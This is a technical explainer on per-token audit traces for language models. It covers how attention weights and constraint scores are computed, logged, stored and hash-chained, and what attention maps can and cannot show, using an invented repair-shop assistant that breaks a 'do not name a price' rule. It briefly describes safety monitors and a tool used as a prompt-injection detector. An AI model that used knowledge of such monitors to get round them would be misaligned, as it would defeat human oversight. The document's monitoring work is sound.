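# Per-token audit traces: what attention maps and constraint scores show about a transformer's output

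## What a per-token audit trace records

A per-token audit trace is a record that software keeps while a language model writes. A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes in one step. For each output token, the trace stores constraint scores, which estimate whether the text so far breaks a stated requirement, and attention data, which show how the model weighted earlier tokens when it produced the new one. It also stores the information needed to reproduce those numbers, such as the model version and settings. An engineer investigating a bad answer could use the trace to find the token where the answer went wrong and see how the model weighted earlier tokens at that step. How reliable this diagnosis is depends on what the numbers measure inside the model.

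### How a transformer writes a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which write one token at a time. In each run, called a forward pass, the model takes the whole text so far, both prompt and output, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

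Inside a forward pass each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (often several thousand of them). The vectors go through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to them. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, write the update for position $i$ at layer $\ell$ as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x$ is the vector, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m$ is what its feed-forward network adds. The vector works like a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream. The feed-forward network treats each position separately. Attention is the one operation that carries information from one position to another, which is why people who want to know what became of an instruction in the prompt tend to look at attention first.

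An attention head is one of many parallel units in a layer that do this carrying. Each head has its own learned matrices, and with them it computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into shares:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

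Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and the exponentiate-and-divide step is the softmax. If three positions have scaled products of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write the whole operation in matrix form as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k})V$. Their formula leaves out the restriction to earlier positions that text-writing models add.

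Each share $A_{ij}$ is an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the weights of one head at one step sum to 1. The head adds up the value vectors in those proportions, and a final matrix turns the sum into the head's addition to the residual stream. An attention weight does not show how large a token's value vector is or what it contains. That requires the contribution vector, which is the weight times the token's transformed value vector.

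An attention map is the table of these weights for one head, or an average over heads, with a row for each reading position. Llama-2-7B, one of the models used in *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each new token adds 1,024 rows of weights. Reporting a single figure for "the attention" at a token therefore means choosing how to summarize those rows.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the newest position by one more matrix to get a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into a probability distribution, and the software picks the next token from it.

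### Constraints, scores and attention to the constraint

A constraint is a requirement that the output must meet, such as a fact to respect, a format to follow, or a topic to avoid. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who study factual questions, treat each constraint as a pair. The first part is the constraint span, the tokens in the prompt that state the constraint, such as the name of the director whose films the user wants. The second is a verifier, a function that returns 1 if the generated text satisfies the constraint and 0 if it does not.

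A constraint score is a number for each output token that estimates whether the output so far breaks the constraint. A higher score means a violation is more likely, whereas a verifier gives only a yes or no. The score may come from a fixed rule, a second model, or a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations.

In an invented example, a repair shop runs a chat assistant whose prompt contains the sentence "Do not name a price", and the assistant replies "The repair costs about 90 dollars". If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the trace might hold the following illustrative values.

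| Output token | Constraint score | Attention to the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| repair | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| costs | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| about | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 90 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| dollars | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The scores stay low while the sentence could still go anywhere, climb at "costs" and "about", and jump at "90". (A verifier would still pass the text at "about", since no price has appeared yet. The 0.35 there is either an error in the estimate or a forecast that has leaked into it.)

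The right-hand column shows attention to the constraint, a term for any measure of how much attention goes to the constraint span. Here it is the sum of the weights on the rule's five words, averaged over all heads. Other measures are just as legitimate. Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the largest value among the span's tokens, and they compute it for both the weights and the lengths of the contribution vectors.

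The two columns also come from different forward passes. The attention weights beside "90" come from the pass that chose "90", when "about" was the newest token. The score beside "90" comes from the next pass, because "90" must be in the text before it can be scored. *PGuard* (2026), a safety scorer that reads the model's internal vectors, follows the same timing. It uses the vector at each position to assess the text up to and including that token, while the same pass predicts the next token. Anyone who overlooks this offset will match one token's score with the attention weights of the token next to it.

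Attention to the constraint is different from a constraint score, although some papers call their attention measures "scores". Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, call the proportion of attention that goes to the constraints a "Constraint Attention Score". *ReasoningGuard* (2025) ranks candidate lines of reasoning by an "Injection Attention Score", the attention that goes to an inserted safety phrase. Neither number estimates whether the text violates a constraint, and neither has a fixed relation to success. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found more attention to the constraint in correct factual answers than in wrong ones. Qi and colleagues found the reverse for a different kind of failure. When a model failed a task with added constraints that it could solve without them, it had typically given those constraints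 more attention than in the cases where it still succeeded. The 0.31 in the table therefore can't be read as a good or bad sign until someone has established whether higher attention goes with success or failure for that model and that kind of constraint.

### One peak, three readings

In the example, attention to the constraint is highest at the token that breaks it. At least three computations could have produced that row.

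On the override reading, the heads carried the content of the rule forward, this lowered the probability of a price, and other parts of the model raised it by more. In everyday terms, the model weighed the rule and overrode it. On the priming reading, the heads mainly carried forward the word "price". The "do not" had little effect, and the rule made a price more likely by supplying the topic. On the idle reading, nothing came of the peak at all. The value vectors behind the large weights were small, or later layers cancelled what they added, and the model would have written "90" with its attention anywhere else. (This is less far-fetched than it sounds, since some tokens, known as attention sinks, regularly draw large weights while contributing little content.)

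The trace is the same under all three readings, but they call for different repairs. If the cause is priming, the shop should reword the rule so that it doesn't mention prices. If the cause is override, rewording may not help, and filtering the finished text is safer. If the attention was idle, the right-hand column is no guide to either repair.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) describes a real counterpart. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. He measured the forbidden word's probability with and without the instruction. The model's top-choice answer broke the rule on 624 prompts. In 39.9% of those failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough, which matches the override reading. In 27.2%, it raised the probability, which matches the priming reading. In the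 remaining 32.9%, it lowered the probability by 0.1 or less. This last group somewhat resembles the idle reading, although Rana measured the effect of the whole instruction, not of the attention weights alone.

Attention to the instruction barely helped to identify failures. Among prompts where the model already strongly favoured the forbidden word, the average share of attention on that word inside the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The forbidden word received more attention than "Do not", as might be expected from priming, in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes. For the same strongly favoured words, the clearer difference was in the last layer's feed-forward network, which an attention map does not record. That network raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention in the same layer lowered it by 0.8 and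 1.2 respectively.

Rana tested one fairly small model on one-word answers. His instructions also contain the word that the output must avoid, whereas the repair shop's rule contains "price" and the output contains "90". Rana points out that part of the contrast between failures and successes follows from the definition of a failure, which requires a high probability for the forbidden word. Still, he sorted his cases by comparing a run with the instruction to a run without it. A trace of a single run lacks that comparison, so it can't show which reading is correct.

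### Accurate record, prediction, explanation

People who disagree about whether attention maps "work" are often asking different questions, and three of them need separate answers for an audit trace.

A per-token audit trace can fail to record accurately what the model computed. vLLM (2026), the project behind a popular open-source engine for serving language models, explains that such engines avoid building the full table of attention weights because doing so is slow. A logger therefore has to compute the weights, or some digest of them, separately. Recomputed values can also differ from the originals. Rana ran the same prompts in different batches and found that numerical precision alone changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003 and by as much as 0.18.

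Another question is whether the trace predicts failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random failure above a random success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calculating it requires outputs labelled as failures and successes. A pattern present in nine out of ten failures may not predict failure, because it may also be common in successes, as with Rana's attention pattern.

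The remaining question is whether the trace explains why the model produced the output. An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. "The model looked at the rule and broke it anyway" is a very plausible account of the repair shop's trace, but it is faithful only if the override reading is true. Kadem and Zheng, who review the argument over attention as explanation, stress that the two properties are independent and that observation alone cannot establish faithfulness. Testing it requires removing or altering the component that the explanation names and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They describe earlier experiments in which very different attention patterns gave identical predictions, and others in which removing the most-attended tokens often changed very little.

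Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. For example, a probe could flag every price the assistant names without explaining why it named them, and an attention map could be logged perfectly but be useless for prediction.

### Existing parts, and the search for a whole

The per-token audit trace is a design assembled from existing parts, not an established product. Scoring is already well advanced. *PGuard* runs its scorer alongside the model's forward pass inside a serving engine, and *Run One, Get Two* (2026) computes a safety score at every generated token and can stop the output once the score reaches a threshold. *TRACE* (Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing, 2026) comes closer to an audit record. During detection, it assigns the text a sequence of "concepts" from a learned codebook of 800 and saves that sequence, which an auditor can examine later.

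Tools for recording attention are newer. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) notes that the standard vLLM package gives no access to attention or other internal states, and supplies a plug-in that does. A March 2026 post from the vLLM project introduces another plug-in, Glassbox, which logs compact features of attention during generation. At the time, its developers had not yet tested how those features correlate with failures.

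Other papers use "audit" for records that are not made token by token. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for a tamper-evident ledger of events in a model's life, such as fine-tuning and deployment. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) audits a model's written reasoning step by step, with a claim, its cited passages and an optional confidence for each step.

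A non-exhaustive search found no published system that records constraint scores and attention data side by side and evaluates them together. A second system called *TRACE* (2026), short for Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression, puts a safety verdict next to an attention map. But the map comes from the safety classifier, not the model that wrote the text, and it covers a single unsafe example, which the paper treats as a qualitative observation.

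The closest system to a per-token audit trace is LEMON, a monitor that takes in a model's attention maps and token probabilities as the model writes, and outputs a score after every token. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built LEMON and trained it on five models at a time to detect hallucinated tokens, meaning content that the source text does not support. They then tested it on a sixth model left out of training. The better of its two variants reached an average AUROC of 0.69, against 0.60 for a detector that used token probabilities alone. For some of the models, the labels came from another language model rather than people. Monitoring added about 6% to the time per token on Llama-2-13B, the largest of these models.

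That is evidence about prediction. LEMON computes its score from its attention data, so it has no separate constraint score. If both columns of the repair shop's trace came from LEMON, the alarm at "90" and the attention peak at "90" would largely be the same evidence counted twice.

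## How a trace is designed, captured and stored

A reviewer needs to know whether the same tool produced both the alarm and the attention figure before counting them as two pieces of evidence. A usable record therefore states which program produced each number, from which forward pass, and under which rule.

### The record for "90"

The table shows one workable design, with invented values for the repair shop's token "90". Several fields stay the same for a whole answer, so the logger writes them once, as a header. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data changes the hash.

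| Field | Value | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Header, once per answer** | | |
| Model | shop-7b, weights hash 9f3c | whether a rerun uses the same weights |
| Tokenizer | version 2, hash 51ab | whether token positions still point to the same words |
| Engine | name, version, GPU type, 16-bit precision | why a rerun differs slightly |
| Sampling | temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, seed 4711 | how the software drew from the probabilities |
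| Constraint R1 | "Do not name a price", prompt tokens 12–16 | whether the span covers the whole rule and nothing else |
| Scorer for R1 | price-probe 1.3, alarm at 0.90 | whether the alarm fired when it should have |
| Attention rule | sum over the span, mean of all 1,024 heads | whether two attention figures are comparable |
| **Record, once per token** | | |
| Token | output position 5, ID 2421, "90" | exactly what the model wrote |
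| Probability | 0.42, before temperature | whether "90" was a likely choice or an unlucky draw |
| Score for R1 | 0.94, from pass 6 | where the answer went wrong |
| Attention to R1 | 0.31, from pass 5 | how the heads weighted the rule when the model chose "90" |
| Action | alert sent, generation continued | why "dollars" follows |
| Previous record | hash c07e | whether someone has altered the log |

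The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and the logger should record its version, which is easy to forget. "Prompt tokens 12–16" means "Do not name a price" only under the version that produced those tokens. Under another version, the same numbers might point to half the rule and the start of the next sentence, and the attention figure would still look normal. The logger should also store the token IDs, because tokenizing the finished text again doesn't always reproduce the original tokens. An October 2025 post by vLLM describes this drift in reinforcement learning and proposes having the engine return the IDs along with the text.

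A trace should record a token's probability together with the sampling settings. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before a token is drawn, and top-p limits the draw to the most probable tokens. "90" had a probability of 0.42, so the model was fairly likely to produce it. If the probability had been 0.01, "90" would have been an unlucky draw, and lowering the temperature might be enough to fix the problem.

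Scores need a version number because developers retrain scorers, and 0.94 from version 1.3 may not mean the same as 0.94 from version 1.4. The action field matters most when the software does more than send an alert. If the software had rejected "90" and sampled another token, the record would also need to include the rejected "90". Otherwise, the trace would show no sign of a problem.

### Why the attention rule comes first

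Anyone who searches 1,024 heads after a failure will find a striking one. If each head had a 1% chance of peaking on the rule at any given token for unrelated reasons, about ten heads would do so at "90". Developers therefore have to fix the list of heads and layers, the way of combining them, and the span before anyone sees the failure. If they choose the heads by looking at data, they should use prompts that they don't later use as evidence.

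The blog post *X-raying a Transformer Forward Pass* describes a working logger that writes attention data to a file and labels each earlier token as "expected" or "unexpected", using a list that the developer supplies for each prompt. The word "capital" counts as unexpected in a prompt about Paris, which the model completed acceptably, but as expected in a prompt about Myanmar, where the model gave the old capital. In the Myanmar prompt, "Myanmar" itself counts as unexpected. The post concludes that attention to unexpected tokens dominated in the wrong answer, and it reports 14 attended positions there against 9 in the right one. Neither difference can be attributed to the model's error, because the labels were inconsistent between prompts and the prompts themselves had 14 and 9 positions.

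IBM's plug-in vLLM Hook handles this better because its user names the heads in a configuration file before the run. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example file that lists 41 heads, by layer and number, for one of IBM's Granite models. Finding those heads is a separate step outside the engine, and the list is valid only for that model and task. A trace that stores the file's hash in its header can show which heads the operator chose and when.

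### How much of the map to keep

Take a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a context of 4,096 tokens. One output token then has

$$32 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 = 4{,}194{,}304$$

attention weights. At two bytes each that is 8.4 MB, and an answer of 500 tokens needs about 4.2 GB, for a text that would itself fit in a few kilobytes. One number per head needs 2 KB a token, or about 1 MB for the answer.

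There are options in between. The sizes below are for the same model, with 128 entries in each query and key and an average context of 4,096 tokens over the answer.

| What the logger keeps | 500 output tokens | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Every attention weight | 4.2 GB | the value vectors, and so the size of each contribution |
| Keys for prompt and answer, queries for the answer only | 1.3 GB | the same, and someone must recompute the weights |
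| Ten largest weights per head, with positions | 20 MB | small weights, even where they add up to a lot |
| Four singular values per head | 4 MB | which tokens received the attention |
| Sum over the constraint span, per head | 1 MB | which word of the rule received it, and where the rest went |
| One average over all heads | 1 KB | which heads were involved |

(Singular values describe the overall shape of a table of numbers, for instance whether one pattern dominates it.)

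The repair shop's trace uses the last row, which loses a great deal because averaging hides the differences between heads. An average of 0.31 could mean that every head put 0.31 of its attention on the rule, or that 317 heads put all of theirs there and the other 707 put none. Heads do differ this much. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) captured the full maps of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a 17-token prompt. In one head, repeated names attended back to their first occurrence. In another, every position attended to the first word, which acted as an attention sink.

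A sum of attention weights over all layers and heads mostly measures the sink. The logger in *X-raying a Transformer Forward Pass* computes this sum, and in the Paris example the start marker, which is the sink, receives 166 while the second "expected" token, "Paris", receives 31.

One sum per head is a sensible minimum, but it isn't quite enough for the shop. To tell the priming reading from the others, a reviewer would at least want the weight on "price" separately from the weight on "Do not". To see whether the attention was idle, they would also want the length of the contribution vectors. Splitting the sum and adding one length makes three numbers per head, or about 3 MB for 500 tokens. The trace is still small, but a reviewer couldn't settle either question from these numbers alone.

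A sum over the rule's span also omits attention to the rest of the prompt, which is a more troublesome loss. If the prompt also contains a price list with the line "standard repair, 90 dollars", that line is the obvious place to look for the source of "90", but a trace that stores only attention to the rule has no entry for it. Nobody can add one later, because the stored sums don't contain the weights. Keeping the ten largest weights per head guards against this fairly well and takes 20 MB.

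### Why a fast engine has no map to save

Serving engines mostly don't store the attention weights anywhere a logger could read them. A GPU has a small amount of very fast memory next to its processors and a much larger, slower main memory. The full table of weights has a row and a column for every token, and writing it to main memory and reading it back takes longer than much of the arithmetic. FlashAttention and similar kernels (programs that run on the GPU) avoid this transfer by working through the keys and values in blocks.

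For one query, write $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ for the scaled product with token $j$. The kernel carries three running quantities: $m$, the largest product so far; $\ell$, the sum of $e^{s_j - m}$; and $o$, the sum of the value vectors weighted by $e^{s_j - m}$. When a new block $B$ arrives, it updates them:

$$m' = \max\big(m, \max_{j \in B} s_j\big)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + \sum_{j \in B} e^{s_j - m'} v_j$$

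After the last block, the head's output is $o/\ell$, which matches the ordinary formula apart from rounding. The attention weight of token $j$ is $e^{s_j - m}/\ell$, but this requires the final $m$ and $\ell$, and by the time the kernel has those, it has already discarded the earlier products. For example, if the scaled products are 2, 1 and 0, the first token's weight appears to be 0.73 after two tokens and drops to its true value of 0.67 only after the third. The kernel therefore never holds the finished weights in memory, where a logger could copy them.

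A logger can get around this either by saving the queries and keys and computing the weights elsewhere, or by having the GPU compute a digest of the weights without writing them out.

### Three tools and what they cost

vLLM Hook takes the first way. Its capture program copies the queries and keys of the chosen layers, and an analysis program later recomputes the weights of the configured heads. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, timed it on a Granite model as a detector of prompt injection, meaning text that smuggles in instructions of its own. A run took 1.072 seconds with detection, against 1.060 seconds for plain vLLM, an overhead of about 1%. Asking the same language model to do the detecting in a separate call took 1.153 seconds, about 9% more than plain vLLM. But this detector computes one score per prompt. The 1% is no guide to what a record for every output token would cost.

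Yu and colleagues, who built a rival system called DMI-Lib, got a very different result. They asked the first version of vLLM Hook for the hidden states (the residual-stream vectors) of all layers while requests arrived at one per second. The typical wait for the first token was 10 to 15 times as long as without the plug-in, and each later token took 5 to 8 times as long. They blame the hooks for making the GPU wait while each one copied its data to main memory, and for preventing the engine from using CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that it can replay without waiting for the CPU. Both measurements may well be right, since Yu and colleagues tested a heavier task. In version 1, dated November 2026, Ko and colleagues keep the CUDA graphs by default. They call the remaining slowdown small but give no figure.

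In DMI-Lib, a capture point in the model's code copies the data into a separate buffer on the GPU, and the model keeps running while a CPU thread empties the buffer in the background. The software attaches labels such as the request ID and token range only after this step. Yu and colleagues report overheads of 0.4% to 6.8% when processing batches offline and about 6% on average under moderate online load. In a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the buffer reduced the overhead per generated token from 64% to 5%.

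Those low figures cover hidden states and other vectors, but not attention weights. DMI-Lib can't read the weights from a fast kernel either, for the reason above. To get them, the user has to switch to "eager" attention, slower code that writes out the whole map. In a stress test with 325 capture points, including attention maps, processing prompts took roughly seven to eight times as long as normal. The captured data saturated the connection between GPU and CPU, and a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown.

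When that happens, the operator can make the model wait or let the logger skip some requests. In one test, skipping cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. That tradeoff suits performance monitoring, but it is risky for an audit because one of the built-in policies drops the newest requests first, so the gaps occur at the busiest moments rather than at random. The trace should at least record each skip, so that an auditor can distinguish a skipped request from one that never arrived.

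Yu and colleagues also checked whether capturing data changes the output. On Qwen3-0.6B, most capture points left the output identical to the last bit. Capturing queries and keys changed it at the usual 16-bit precision, because this stopped the compiler from merging neighbouring operations and so changed the rounding. At 32 bits the outputs matched. The 16-bit result is inconvenient because recomputing attention requires the queries and keys. The record is still accurate for the run it describes, but if the shop turns logging on only when it investigates a complaint, the logged computation will differ slightly from the one that produced the complaint.

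Glassbox, the other vLLM plug-in, computes digests on the GPU. Some of them concern the table of raw products $S = QK^{\top}$, before the softmax. To find the singular values of $S$, an algorithm only needs to multiply $S$ by vectors, and

$$S v = Q\,(K^{\top} v)$$

so it can multiply by $K^{\top}$ and then by $Q$ and never form $S$. With 4,096 tokens and 128 entries per key, that takes about 1 million multiplications per head, where forming $S$ takes about 2.1 billion. The softmax blocks this shortcut for the attention weights themselves. There glassbox uses a block-by-block kernel like the one described above, but puts vectors of its own choosing in place of the value vectors.

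This second trick could give the shop the number it wants. Assigning 1 to each token of the rule and 0 to every other token makes $o/\ell$ the sum of the weights on the rule. This gives one number per head without storing a map. Glassbox's five groups of features don't include this sum, and nobody seems to have measured its overhead.

In its developers' example configuration, glassbox samples most of its features every 32 generated tokens rather than at every token, and only for a handful of heads. The repair shop's six-word reply would end before the first sample. A user can shorten the interval, but vLLM left overhead measurements to a later post, so how much that would slow the engine is unknown. This description of glassbox is provisional because it comes from a preview copy of a blog post, which vLLM's *All Posts* didn't list in December 2026.

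### Recomputing a trace afterwards

For many operators the cheapest design is to log very little and rebuild the attention data only for the answers that someone questions. This needs the stored token IDs and the same model. The reviewer feeds prompt and answer back in as one text, and a single forward pass with eager attention yields the rows for every output token. The pass draws no tokens, so the seed plays no part in it. (The seed matters only for the different question of whether the model would write the same answer again.)

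The rebuilt numbers will rarely match the originals exactly. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and the order depends on the kernel and on which other requests share the batch. Most of the shifts Rana measured were tiny, but the largest could change which token scores highest.

The reviewer can check the replay against the stored probability. If the log has 0.42 for "90" and the replay gives 0.41, the two runs were probably close. If the replay gives 0.15, something differs, perhaps the weights or the tokenizer, and the reviewer shouldn't rely on the rebuilt attention map until they know what. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because different internal numbers can lead to the same probability.

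Exact replay is possible, but it slows generation. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, since the training program has to reproduce what the serving engine computed. In November 2025, the vLLM project described how kernels whose results don't depend on the batch can make the two agree bit for bit. In October 2026, it announced identical log-probabilities for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 91% of the usual generation speed. This agreement relies on matching arithmetic in both runs. A replay that switches to eager attention to obtain the attention map changes the arithmetic, so its attention weights are again only close to the originals.

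Replay also requires the model to be available. If the shop rents its model from a provider who withdraws that version, the header will still identify the weights by their hash, but nobody will be able to run them. An operator who rents a model therefore has to capture the attention data when the model generates the output, and can do so only if the provider gives access to the model's internals.

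### Keeping the log intact and private

A log that its owner can quietly edit is poor evidence in a dispute. Glassbox writes its results to a plain text file with one record per line, and anyone with access to such a file can change 0.94 to 0.49 without leaving a mark. The "previous record" field is there to prevent this. Each record includes the hash of the one before:

$$h_t = H(r_t, h_{t-1})$$

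where $r_t$ is the content of record $t$ and $H$ the hash function. Changing the record for "90" changes its hash, which no longer matches the one stored with "dollars", and so on to the end. Someone who controls the whole file could still recompute every hash from the edited record onward. So the operator should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, who then holds a fixed point that no later edit can match.

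The chain protects a record only once the record has entered it. If the logger stored the wrong pass's attention beside the score, the chain will preserve that mistake. Records can also be lost before they enter the chain. IBM's *vLLM.hook* documentation describes both synchronous and asynchronous saving. Asynchronous saving is usually faster, but a crash can lose the last few records, which are likely to be the interesting ones. Numbering the records and storing the final token count with each answer makes such gaps visible.

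The trace also creates a privacy risk because it contains everything the customer typed. Deleting the text and keeping only the internal data may not solve this. In the first layer, the model computes each token's key from little more than the token's vocabulary entry and position. Anyone with the model's weights can repeat that calculation for every vocabulary entry and find the one that matches the stored key. Stored queries and keys therefore need the same protection as the conversation. Sums per head are smaller and reveal far less, which are both reasons to prefer them.

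Glassbox can send its results through vLLM's existing monitoring channel, which may deliver them to an outside company such as Datadog. Removing a record from a chain of hashes breaks the chain, so operators usually encrypt each conversation with its own key and compute the hashes over the encrypted records. When a customer asks for deletion, the operator destroys the key, which makes the content unreadable while the chain can still be verified.

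### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It defines these events by their purpose, which is to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and to support monitoring by the provider after the system is on the market and by the organisation that uses it. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

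Article 12 doesn't mention token probabilities, activations or attention weights, so a provider could plausibly comply with a log of inputs, outputs, versions and alarms. There is a stronger case that the article covers constraint scores. If a provider relies on them to notice that a system has become risky, an alarm at 0.94 looks very much like an event the article is meant to capture. It is hard to make the same case for the attention column. The duty wouldn't normally apply to the repair shop's assistant, because the Act doesn't class answering customers' questions about repairs as a high-risk use.

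The duty doesn't apply to anyone yet. High-risk obligations were due to begin in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

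## What the mathematics of attention allows a map to show

In the repair shop's trace, 0.31 of the attention went to the rule at the step where the model produced "90". The formulas inside an attention head are enough to limit what that number can mean, because each weight multiplies a vector that the map doesn't show, and after the first layer that vector contains information from more than one word.

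### A head's output as a sum

Write $x_j$ for the vector that a head reads at position $j$, $W_V$ for the matrix that turns it into a value vector, and $W_O$ for the final matrix that the head applies to its weighted sum. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use this to rewrite the head's output at position $i$. For a model that only looks back, their formula becomes

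$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

where $b_V$ is a learned constant that some models omit. Each term $A_{ij} f(x_j)$ is a contribution vector, and an attention map stores only its first factor.

Suppose a head gives "Do" a weight of 0.7 and "price" a weight of 0.3, and their transformed value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2.0. Their contributions then have lengths $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ and $0.3 \times 2.0 = 0.6$. The map shows "Do" with more than twice the weight of "price", although "price" adds a vector more than eight times as long.

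Kobayashi and colleagues checked how much this matters in BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text in both directions and fills in missing words. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through it. Within an average head, the lengths of $f(x)$ had a standard deviation of 22% of their mean, so for most words the weight is a fair guide to the size of the contribution. It is a worse guide for a few special tokens. For the separator that marks the end of each paragraph, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the more attention it received, the shorter its vector tended to be. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, with no matching difference in their weights. If text-writing models show the same pattern, the weight on "not" overstates its contribution compared with the weight on "price".

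The lengths of contributions can also mislead, because contributions can cancel. If two tokens have weights of 0.5 each and transformed values $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0.2)$, their contributions are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0.1)$. Each is about 1 long, but they sum to $(0, 0.1)$. A log of lengths would show two strong contributions even though the head adds almost nothing. Contributions from different heads can cancel in the same way, because the layer adds the heads' outputs.

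### Why softmax encourages sinks

A head can't switch itself off. Its weights are all positive and sum to 1, so the output is always an average of the vectors $f(x_j)$, whether or not any of them is useful at that step. The simplest way to an output near zero is a token with a very short transformed vector and a key that matches almost any query. If that token's vector has length 0.05 and all the others have length 2, then a weight of 0.97 on it keeps the output shorter than

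$$0.97 \times 0.05 + 0.03 \times 2 \approx 0.11$$

Such a token is an attention sink. The first token suits the role in a text-writing model because every later position can read it. In BERT the separator is present in every input, and Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that attention to it amounts to doing nothing. The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there support this. (The argument shows why a sink would be useful during training. It doesn't prove that training must produce one, since a head could also reach a small output by cancellation.)

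Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use sinks as a warning signal for wrong answers. They score each token by the average weight it receives from its own position and all later ones. With positions counted from 1 to $T$, that is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A_{ui}$$

This score doesn't include value vectors, so a high score doesn't establish that the token is idle. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top-scoring token was almost always in the prompt, typically the start marker, while lower-ranked tokens were often in the model's own answer. Binkowski and colleagues found that the layers that helped their detector most tended to be those where the length of the attention output differed most between wrong and right answers. They therefore separate idle sinks from "computationally active" ones,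 whose long value vectors can dominate a head's output. They found the pattern in only some layers and leave the question of cause to later experiments.

Sinks also complicate comparisons between tokens. Suppose that in one head the exponentiated products add up to 1 for the rule, 1 for the other words and 7.1 for the sink. The rule's share is $1/9.1 = 0.11$. If the sink's product then falls to 1.2 and nothing else changes, the rule's share rises to $1/3.2 = 0.31$. So attention to the rule can jump from "about" to "90" without the model's queries matching the rule any better. A logger could guard against this by also storing the sink's weight.

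### Attention to a position is not attention to the word there

Each column of an attention map is labeled with a word, but the vector at that position holds a single token only in the first layer's input. The first layer's heads copy information between positions, so the second layer takes in vectors that combine information from several tokens, and each later layer mixes them further.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much each input token influences the vector at its own position in BERT, using 408 short texts. They used gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change in each input token would move the vector at a given position. After the first layer, a token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the influence on the vector at its own position. This fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last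 two layers, some other token had the largest influence at 30% of positions.

The original word can usually be recovered even from a last-layer vector. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from last-layer vectors back to input vectors, then looked for the nearest token in the same text. They recovered 93% of the tokens. The label "price" above a column therefore usually matches the word the vector started from, but it leaves out most of the information a head may be using there.

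In the shop's rule, the position of "price" can take in information from "Do not name a", but the position of "not" receives nothing from "price", because positions in a text-writing model can't attend to later ones. By layer 20, the vector at "price" may well represent a forbidden topic. Heavy attention to it at that depth could therefore carry the prohibition, even though a reviewer might mistake it for priming. Logging the weight on "price" separately from the weight on "Do not" is useful mainly in the lowest layers.

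Information from the rule can also move to tokens outside its span. A head in layer 5 might copy the rule's content to the full stop after "price", and a head in layer 12 might read it from there when the model generates "90". The layer 12 head's attention weight then falls outside prompt tokens 12–16, so the trace doesn't count it. Low measured attention to the constraint is therefore weak evidence that the rule had no effect.

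### What the rest of the model adds

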